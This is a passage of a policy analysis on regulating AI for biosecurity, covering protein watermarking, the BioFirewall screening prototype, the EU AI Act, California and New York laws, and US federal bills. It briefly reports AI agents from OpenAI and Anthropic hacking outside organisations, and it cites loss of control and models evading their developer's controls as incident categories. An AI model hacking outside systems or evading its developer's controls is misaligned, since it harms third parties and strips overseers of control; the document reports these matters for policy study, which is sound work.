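SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's proof of concept, marks proteins as a model designs them. An algorithm adjusts particular amino acids, the units that make up a protein's chain, to leave a pattern that an ordinary observer would not notice.

When a customer orders DNA for the protein, the provider could use a key to check that the mark is there and matches what the customer declared. NTI suggests building the system into design tools that already have other safeguards. The mark would then give the provider some assurance that the sequence came from a responsible source.

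A mark does not stop anyone from misusing a tool, and a missing mark is weak evidence of danger because natural proteins and designs from other tools have no mark. SynthID Bio would therefore mainly help clear legitimate orders faster, and only if many toolmakers and providers adopted it. NTI sees it as an addition to existing order screening. NTI is also developing a security standard for information about biological designs with the company Lattice Automation, and SynthID Bio could connect to that standard.

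#### Screening a plan with BioFirewall

BioFirewall is prototype software that checks a plan for editing the human genome before anyone orders materials or starts an experiment. Ali and colleagues built it because AI agents can increasingly plan such work with little supervision. The software examines the genetic material to be inserted, where in the genome it would go, the type of edit, whether children could inherit the change, and how large the change is. It then allows the plan, refuses it or flags it for review, and produces a signed record of the decision.

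Some of this information never reaches a DNA provider, who sees the ordered sequence but does not know where in a patient's genome a doctor will insert it. In several early gene-therapy trials, the inserted material activated a nearby gene and contributed to leukaemia. Unlike order screening, a check on the plan can cover that danger.

However, BioFirewall mostly addresses a different danger from the one that led governments to screen DNA. Ali and colleagues leave pathogen sequences to DNA providers, and BioFirewall currently covers only human genome editing. It is better evidence that someone can build a check at the design stage than that such a check would prevent a biological attack.

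The test results are mixed. A classifier for the inserted material caught 72 percent of harmless stand-ins for toxins and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of ordinary sequences. The 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate is wide, from 43 to 89 percent. This classifier is not part of the software that Ali and colleagues released. The check on location did only modestly better than chance. Given one gene that can drive cancer when something is inserted near it and one that does not, it would rank the dangerous gene higher about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

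BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but all of them came from three templates, so the test provides little assurance about the much more varied plans of real laboratories. If the 288 plans were independent, the true rate of wrongful refusals would probably be no more than about 1 percent, but that upper limit rises to 63 percent if they count as only three independent cases.

Ali and colleagues also asked general-purpose models to do the screening. The models were unreliable at judging raw sequences, and the open-weight ones were easier to manipulate than BioFirewall, which applies fixed rules to defined parts of the plan. Nobody has yet tested the whole process, from a user's request to the final order, against a determined attacker. The software is free to download, but a laboratory that wanted to rely on it would first have to secure the system that signs its approvals.

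## What does the law already require of AI developers?

The European Union and California already place legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws treat biological weapons as one danger among several. They probably don't require developers of biological AI models to do anything about misuse. Congress has not passed a law giving any federal agency broad authority over AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers.

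### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. (The Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market a "provider", which here doesn't mean a DNA synthesis provider.) The lower tier covers every general-purpose model on the EU market, including those of foreign companies, but does little to prevent misuse of biology. It requires developers to document how they trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to *Article 53* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

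The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced abilities could cause harm on a large scale, for instance to public health. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four further duties for their developers:

- evaluate the model by recognised methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development and use;
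- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The last duty in Article 55 corresponds to guarding a model's parameters. The second leaves the method open, so a developer may use refusals, classifiers, managed access or something else. Article 55 does not explicitly require developers to identify their users, though identifying customers is one of a DNA provider's two basic duties.

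The Act places models in the upper tier mainly according to how much computation their training used, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model lacks the abilities that would justify the label. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts.

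#### The code of practice

To show that they comply with Article 55, developers can rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), specifically its chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the chapter must always assess four kinds of risk, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Before a release or a major update, they estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

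Under the code, developers can thus meet a legal duty by using capability thresholds similar to those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The code also leaves much of the judgment to developers, who make the first decision about how much biological risk is too much. DNA providers, by comparison, get their list of sequences of concern from a government.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed, but the trade publication PPC Land reported that Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

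#### Openly released models

Developers who publish a model's parameters under a genuinely free licence get a partial exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they can skip the technical documentation and, if they are based outside the EU, need not appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so developers of the largest open-weight models must meet all the duties in Article 55.

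Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold exempts thousands of small firms. It also means that someone who further trains an open-weight model on biological data will rarely take on any duties under these rules, even if the training makes the model much more capable in biology.

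#### Enforcement so far

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. By comparison, the Senate's bill on DNA synthesis would cap damages against a company at $750,000.

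The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

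The first hard case concerns computer security. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A narrow reading would also make it harder to act on a dangerous biological ability that a developer finds or uses before release.

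### Does the AI Act cover biological models?

Most of this argument has been about ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest, which makes it useful for designing new proteins. Anyone can download the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters. The company offers the two larger ones only through its own service, which filters requests for safety.

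ESM3's developer would have duties on misuse only if the model counted as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It does not settle whether many different tasks within protein biology are enough.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines make it harder for a model to count as general-purpose. Under the indicative test in paragraph 17, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* that developers of biological models may reasonably conclude from this test that they are exempt. She considers this a serious mistake by the regulator because biological models could make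 an attack far more destructive, while chatbots mainly make attacks possible for more people.

Hopkins proposes two ways to bring biological models under the Act without amending it. The AI Office could declare that "language" includes the language of proteins or DNA, because paragraph 17 does not specify human language. Or it could use paragraph 20, which covers a model that fails the test but "exceptionally" displays significant generality. Hopkins compares ESM3's large store of biological knowledge and its ability to relate sequence, structure and function with the abilities that make chatbots general. She adds that people can combine several narrow biological models into a system that does much more than any one of them.

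Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, want the same result but doubt that the present guidelines allow it. Paragraph 19 explains the language test by saying that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it mentions speech, which strongly suggests that "language" means human language. The guidelines also list models of weather or "physical systems" as examples that don't qualify, and ESM3 looks rather like one of those. Qureshi and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument on the first of Hopkins's two routes. The second, under paragraph 20, is more open because the Commission says that every case needs individual assessment.

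#### How large was the training run?

The two works also disagree about a number that matters. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version of ESM3, while Hopkins gives 10^24 for the largest. Hopkins's version is much more plausible. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data, that the model processes. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues cite, that gives:

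6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

This is less than a tenth of the 10^23 threshold in paragraph 17. The same calculation for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, gives about 4.5 × 10^23, which is above the threshold and fairly close to Hopkins's figure. So if the AI Office accepted that proteins are a language, paragraph 17 would probably cover the largest version, which EvolutionaryScale already controls, but not the version that anyone can download, which only paragraph 20 would cover.

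#### The second hurdle

If the model counted as general-purpose, it would face only the lower tier of duties. For the downloadable version, that might mean little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Even the largest version used about a tenth of the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, so the higher tier would apply only if the Commission designated the model as posing such a risk.

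Annex XIII of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the criteria for designating a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. They include the type of data a model takes in and produces, with "biological sequences" as the example. Qureshi and colleagues treat this as a sign that lawmakers had biological risk in mind. It is weaker evidence that lawmakers meant to cover specialised models, since a chatbot can also read and write sequences. But the annex also refers to the state of the art for each type of data, which would help the Commission compare ESM3 with other protein models instead of with the best chatbots.

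Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

| Remedy | Who would have to act | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 | Commission | Settles one model at a time |
| Drop or widen the language test in the guidelines | Commission | Guidelines do not bind courts |
| Amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose | EU legislators | Slow |
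| Use other laws, such as export controls or the proposed Biotech Act | EU legislators and the Commission | Export controls do not address misuse inside the EU |

They favour the first two together. Hopkins prefers general guidance to decisions on individual models, because such decisions could be inconsistent and would not cover models that nobody brought to the AI Office.

Whether ESM3 should be subject to such duties is a separate question. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that no experiment supports them. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Hopkins responds to concerns about research by saying that only the most powerful models would face strict duties and that models built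 solely for science are exempt. That exemption would reassure universities, but it would also exempt a risky model from a university group.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

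SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, and the one relevant to biology is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than another such model, which brings it close to the idea of uplift.

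A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it recognises and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders contributed to them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

Leading developers published similar documents before the law required them. SB 53 adds a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a company breaks its own rules, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. A company may still change its rules, for example by rewriting a capability threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

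Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and theft of model parameters that leads to injury. A suspicious conversation or a blocked account would not normally qualify. The reporting duty for AI developers therefore starts at a much later stage than the one for DNA screeners, who will soon have to tell the authorities about flagged orders.

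Amendments in 2026 brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, largely into line with California's law. It uses the same thresholds for computation and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk. It differs mainly in its reporting deadline and penalties. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. The amendments removed a provision that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both states now mainly require developers to disclose their plans and keep to them, and neither sets a minimum standard for safeguards.

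Neither law is likely to apply to a specialised biological model. ESM3's largest version was trained with about a hundredth of the computation needed to meet the threshold, and a model trained on proteins may not be broad enough to be covered even if it met the threshold.

### Federal action in the United States

For about 15 months, the federal government had a rule written for biological models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about very large training runs, how they protected the models' parameters, and what their safety tests had found, including on biological weapons. The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations for most models, but 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The largest version of ESM3 was well over the lower threshold.

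The same order led to the 2024 framework for DNA synthesis screening, so it covered both AI developers and DNA providers. It placed modest duties on developers, who had to report dangerous results but not fix them. Unlike the synthesis rules, the reporting threshold for biological models has not been replaced since President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a hackathon paper, compared 18 American and British policies with what protein-design tools can do and found that most of the policies apply only after a model has produced its output. A weekend project is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but the federal policies issued since then fit the pattern.

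#### The events of June 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so a company can refuse without breaking the law.

The government nevertheless showed that month that it could stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, describes the result as licensing in practice. A developer would find it hard to prepare for such a system. *The Information* reported in November that the administration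 was refusing to release details of the testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell what biological tests, if any, a model would have to pass.

Export controls have a longer history in biology, where they already restrict the transfer of some materials and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that these rules may be increasing the danger from biological weapons. Their argument is a reason to be cautious about using export controls in place of a law on AI models.

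#### Computational research under the July 2026 policy

In July 2026 the White House stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the policy applies to any proposal that includes plans to create or modify such an agent, even when the idea came from a computer. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", a category that includes countries of concern.

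A federally funded laboratory may therefore train and use a model that designs new forms of biological agents. The restriction begins when someone plans to make such an agent, the same dividing line as in NSTM-6. But the White House has promised that a group of agencies will monitor advances where AI and biology meet.

The table shows the position in December 2026. Bills before Congress would add federal duties, but none has become law.

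| Who | What they must do | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Keep documentation, have a copyright policy and summarise training data; partial exemption for open models | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market | Also test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Same dates |
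| Large frontier developers under California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and disclose critical incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| Large frontier developers under New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | From 1 January 2027 |
| Developers in the federal testing framework | Give early access to top models, voluntarily | Order signed in June 2026 |
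| Developers of specialised biological models | Probably nothing specific to misuse under any of these rules | The federal reporting duty ended in January 2025 |

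## What duties have been proposed for AI developers?

Most current proposals would make developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess how dangerous each model is, report serious incidents and let outsiders check the assessments. Few would make developers verify individual users or judge individual requests, although those duties would most resemble a DNA provider's. Biosecurity groups also want rules for specialised biological AI models, which the most detailed bill in Congress would not cover.

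### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had made three major proposals by early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the news site Transformer. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The proposals differ mainly in who tests models and whether developers need permission to release them.

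Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, though she says they are still talking. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for these models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that clause targeted laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals.

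Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, he promised "much-needed oversight" of the most advanced and dangerous AI development.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal backing from both parties. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The outline they published on 19 November covers safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Beyer was still asking experts for comments in November, so the text may change before anyone introduces it.

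| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in early December 2026 | July version in committee; Trahan has revised it | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Does a developer need approval before release? | No | Yes | Model must meet government standards, and Commerce can block it |
| Who tests or assesses models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators placed inside companies |
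| How does it reach biological weapons? | The July text names them in its definition of catastrophic risk | Presumably through the approval process | Presumably through the government's standards |

Like the DNA bills, these will lapse if they do not pass by 3 January 2027. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law soon afterwards, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

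#### What they would require on biological risk

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats biological weapons as one source of catastrophic risk. It uses the same threshold of harm as California's SB 53 (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). A biological risk qualifies only if the model helps to develop or release a weapon and provides "assistance that is not publicly available".

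Those words could exclude much of the help that worries people. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models in their computer-based study helped beginners largely by finding and combining public information. Like SB 53, the bill also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in "a substantially similar form". The text does not settle whether a good summary of ten published papers falls under that exclusion. A developer could argue that it does. A regulator could reply that the advice itself is not public, even if the papers are, especially when a model diagnoses what went wrong in a particular user's experiment.

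Like the state laws, the July text would probably leave out specialised biological models, because it covers only models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike Biden's 2023 order, it sets no separate, lower threshold for biological models. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller models.

Hashim and colleagues mention no rule specific to biology in MONITOR or SAFE, so whether models were tested for biological risk would depend on the new regulator. Under SAFE, the government would set mandatory safety standards for models, so it could in principle require a model to resist a given level of effort to extract dangerous biological help. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards for models, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

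### Testing and approval before release

MONITOR would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, a written procedure would replace the secretive testing framework developers now face.

SAFE would also require companies to test a model before using it internally. This matters for biology because employees could use a model's dangerous abilities, or a thief could steal the model, months before its public release. The draft would go further and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Slower gains might give DNA screeners and public-health agencies more time to prepare, although Hashim and colleagues discuss this power mainly as a way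 to control AI that builds better AI.

Under the July FRONTIER text, the developer would decide whether to release a model. It would have to publish a report no later than the release, including its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer could redact details to protect public safety but would have to send the regulator the full version. This arrangement is sensible for biology, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help someone misuse it.

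The government could intervene only by an emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost the developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

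It isn't obvious when a biological risk becomes imminent, because even a capable group would need time to turn advice into a weapon. The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk requires only a foreseeable and material possibility of harm. So the Secretary might be able to act as soon as a model could give the relevant help, even without evidence of a plot, though a court might read "imminent" more strictly.

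Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill that also relies on imminence. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that FRONTIER uses, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The company called its proposals "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic also has an interest in limiting this power, because the government forced it to withdraw two models in June.

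#### What biosecurity groups want from the tests

*Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, a joint statement by 15 organisations, covers both general-purpose and biological models. (AIxBio means the overlap of AI and biology.) The statement came out of the INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue among experts from the United States, China and other countries, and the organisations behind it include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, China's Tianjin University biosafety centre and the non-profit Sentinel Bio. It recommends standards on "pre-deployment safety evaluations" and programmes that strengthen safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. For biological models, it suggests assessing the risk before anyone builds the model. That would suit models that developers plan to publish, because safeguards applied after release would come too late.

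The joint statement also calls for governments to be able to run adversarial tests themselves, using harmless substitutes where a real laboratory test would create something dangerous. It cautiously says that governments should "explore" and "consider" many of these measures, and that they should consider mandates where competition between companies keeps good practice from spreading voluntarily. Still, both American and Chinese organisations endorsed the statement, which is evidence that interest in such duties is not confined to one country.

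Any approval process would depend on good tests, but available tests are often out of date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 50 experts in June 2025. One participant said that the research shaping policy at the time was published in 2024 and covered models created in 2022. The federation, a policy research organisation, proposes a "rapid AI×Bio evaluation capability" to measure uplift and track how it changes, and longer-term funding for real-world studies.

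The federation and the joint statement also warn against testing each model in isolation. A general-purpose model might pass a test on its own but pose more risk when it can operate a biological design tool or laboratory equipment. A regulator would have to decide which combinations to test and whether to blame the general-purpose model's developer for a result that depended on someone else's tool.

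The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants AI's defensive uses to get at least as much attention as its misuse, so a licensing process that covered only misuse would not satisfy it. FRONTIER would also weigh benefits, but the way it does so could make its standard surprisingly weak.

### Licensed private auditors

The Belfer Center proposes a "government-authorized private regulatory market" in which "licensed technical auditors enforce AI-biosecurity safeguards" in frontier models. The government would define the safety outcomes, NIST or CAISI would supply technical standards, and private auditors would hold developers to them. The centre also proposes later extending the system abroad through treaties and shared standards.

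NIST will oversee DNA screeners in a similar way, but a screener checks orders for a provider, while an AI auditor would judge whether a developer's own safeguards worked.

The July FRONTIER text contains a detailed version of this idea. It would create two kinds of outside check, depending on the developer's size:

| Developer | Test, over the previous 36 months | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Annual audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
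| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The annual audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

A company with weak biological safeguards could pass the annual audit if it followed its own rules and those rules met the regulator's minimum requirements. The licensed assessor, by contrast, would have to judge whether the rules were good enough. It would report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not negotiate the findings before officials saw them.

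To get a licence, an organisation would submit its planned benchmarks and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The regulator could form expert panels on particular risks to advise on licences. A panel of biologists could presumably reject an assessor whose tests were outdated. The assessor could subcontract the biology to specialists but would remain responsible for the result. It would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

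#### How safe would be safe enough?

The assessor would have to judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. Suppose the assessor expects a model to save 1,000 lives through faster drug research, but also estimates that it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths. The model would meet the standard as literally written, even if a cheap classifier could prevent most of those 100 deaths.

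These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence. But the example shows that a standard based on total benefits and total risks could be less strict for a very useful model. A better standard would also depend on whether an additional safeguard would prevent more harm than it caused. The regulator might achieve much the same result through its minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

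#### Private or public testers

Supporters of private assessors emphasise speed. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, an organisation that backs the FRONTIER Act, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI and that competing assessors could keep improving their methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reasonably objects that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. SAFE uses government testing, placing government evaluators inside companies.

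A private assessor's independence is hard to guarantee if the companies it assesses choose and pay it. FRONTIER would bar annual auditors from accepting payment that depends on their findings, and Anthropic's draft contains a similar condition. That would stop a developer from paying for a particular finding, but an auditor might still be lenient to win next year's contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims currently rely on companies' own tests or on assessors they have chosen, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

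A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants the government to set the rules as well. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition asks for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" and compulsory independent audits. It bases its case mainly on that summer's incidents involving AI agents rather than on biology. FRONTIER would satisfy its request for audits but not for government standards.

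The White House may get developers to hire auditors before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Verifying users and limiting training data

The Federation of American Scientists suggests "risk-tiered managed access for bio-relevant AI capabilities", which is the proposal closest to customer screening. For example, anyone might be able to ask a model about cell biology, while only verified users could use its more advanced design abilities. The federation would combine this with monitoring for unusual behaviour. It presents the proposal as an option for discussion, and the experts at its meeting did not necessarily endorse it. NTI has made a similar proposal for biological tools.

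The joint statement suggests "Know Your Customer" rules (checks on buyers' identities) for DNA synthesis but does not call for AI developers to identify their users. For AI, it focuses on whether developers should publish risky models, and it calls on governments to consider when they might limit access to a model's code, training data or parameters.

FRONTIER's July text does not include user verification among the things a developer's safety framework must cover. A developer would have to publish any generally applicable restrictions on a model, but it could serve anonymous users if its other safeguards were adequate. A licensed assessor might still recommend identity checks for advanced biology as a corrective action, so two developers with different assessors could face different expectations.

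Training data is also missing from FRONTIER's list. The joint statement comes closer, giving an example of a possible limit on open release that would apply to models trained on "high volumes of sensitive biological data". Another Belfer Center paper would restrict access to the data itself. Such a restriction would mainly apply to whoever holds the data, often a public database or a research institution, and would limit what developers could obtain. It could reach a small university group far below every threshold in FRONTIER, and might also affect a vaccine laboratory that has no interest in training models.

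### Securing parameters, reporting incidents and keeping records

FRONTIER's July text would require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they protect "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" (weights are a model's parameters). Because this covers only nonpublic weights, it would stop applying to an open-weight model once the developer published its weights. The text does not specify how strong the protection must be. The Belfer Center lists mandatory standards for model security among the elements missing from current federal law. A common standard would let an auditor compare companies' protections.

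Under FRONTIER, unauthorised access to a model's parameters would count as a "critical safety incident", as would harm from a catastrophic risk or a loss of control over the model. Unlike under California's SB 53, a theft would count even if it had not yet caused injury, which makes sense because a thief can keep a copy and misuse it years later.

A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. A licensed assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft sets the same limit for its evaluators.

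None of these duties clearly covers a user who tries and fails to get dangerous help. FRONTIER's July text would probably not require a company to report suspicious users like those in the five cases Anthropic disclosed, unless harm followed or the users had broken into the model. By contrast, a DNA provider should report an order it cannot clear even if it ships nothing.

The bill's record-keeping rules also concern the model rather than its users. A large developer would have to keep each full audit report for as long as any of its frontier models was in use, plus five years, and keep material redacted from its publications for at least five years. These records would help an investigator work out what the company knew about a model's biological abilities. The bill does not require developers to keep conversations, so an investigator might know that a model could help with a weapon but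 have no record of whom it helped.

### How provider duties translate to developers

DNA providers' duties transfer most easily to AI developers that run their models on their own computers, because these developers can check every request. An open-weight model is more like a benchtop DNA synthesizer sold with no way to enforce checks, so most duties about users cannot apply to it.

| DNA provider's duty | Nearest equivalent for a developer | Does FRONTIER's July text require it? | Main difference |
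|---|---|---|---|
| Compare an order with sequences of concern | Check a request and the model's answer | No; the developer assesses the whole model | Questions have no agreed list of concern |
| Verify the customer and their purpose | Managed access for advanced biology | No | Users ask many questions, often before they have a project |
| Keep records of orders and customers | Keep conversations and account details | No; it covers audit reports and redacted material | Conversations contain much more private information |
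| Report orders that raise unresolved concerns | Report dangerous patterns of use | Only more serious events, such as theft or actual harm | It is less clear what counts as suspicious |
| Let outsiders test the screening | Let outsiders test the model and its safeguards | Partly, through audits and licensed assessors | Testers lack an agreed set of right answers |

#### Checking the order

A DNA synthesis provider can compare the sequence a biologist orders with a government list, and two competent providers using the same list and method should usually agree on whether it matches. AI developers have nothing comparable for checking the questions a biologist might ask a chatbot while planning an experiment. Each developer has to write its own rules about which kinds of help to restrict, and these rules may differ between companies.

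A government could publish a list of restricted topics, but the topic of a question is a poor indicator of how dangerous the answer would be. A school pupil or someone planning an attack might ask "How does this virus enter a cell?", and textbooks already contain the answer. A more precise list of the advice that would help an attacker might itself help attackers. Officials might share a confidential list with developers, but outsiders would then struggle to tell whether a model refused too many requests.

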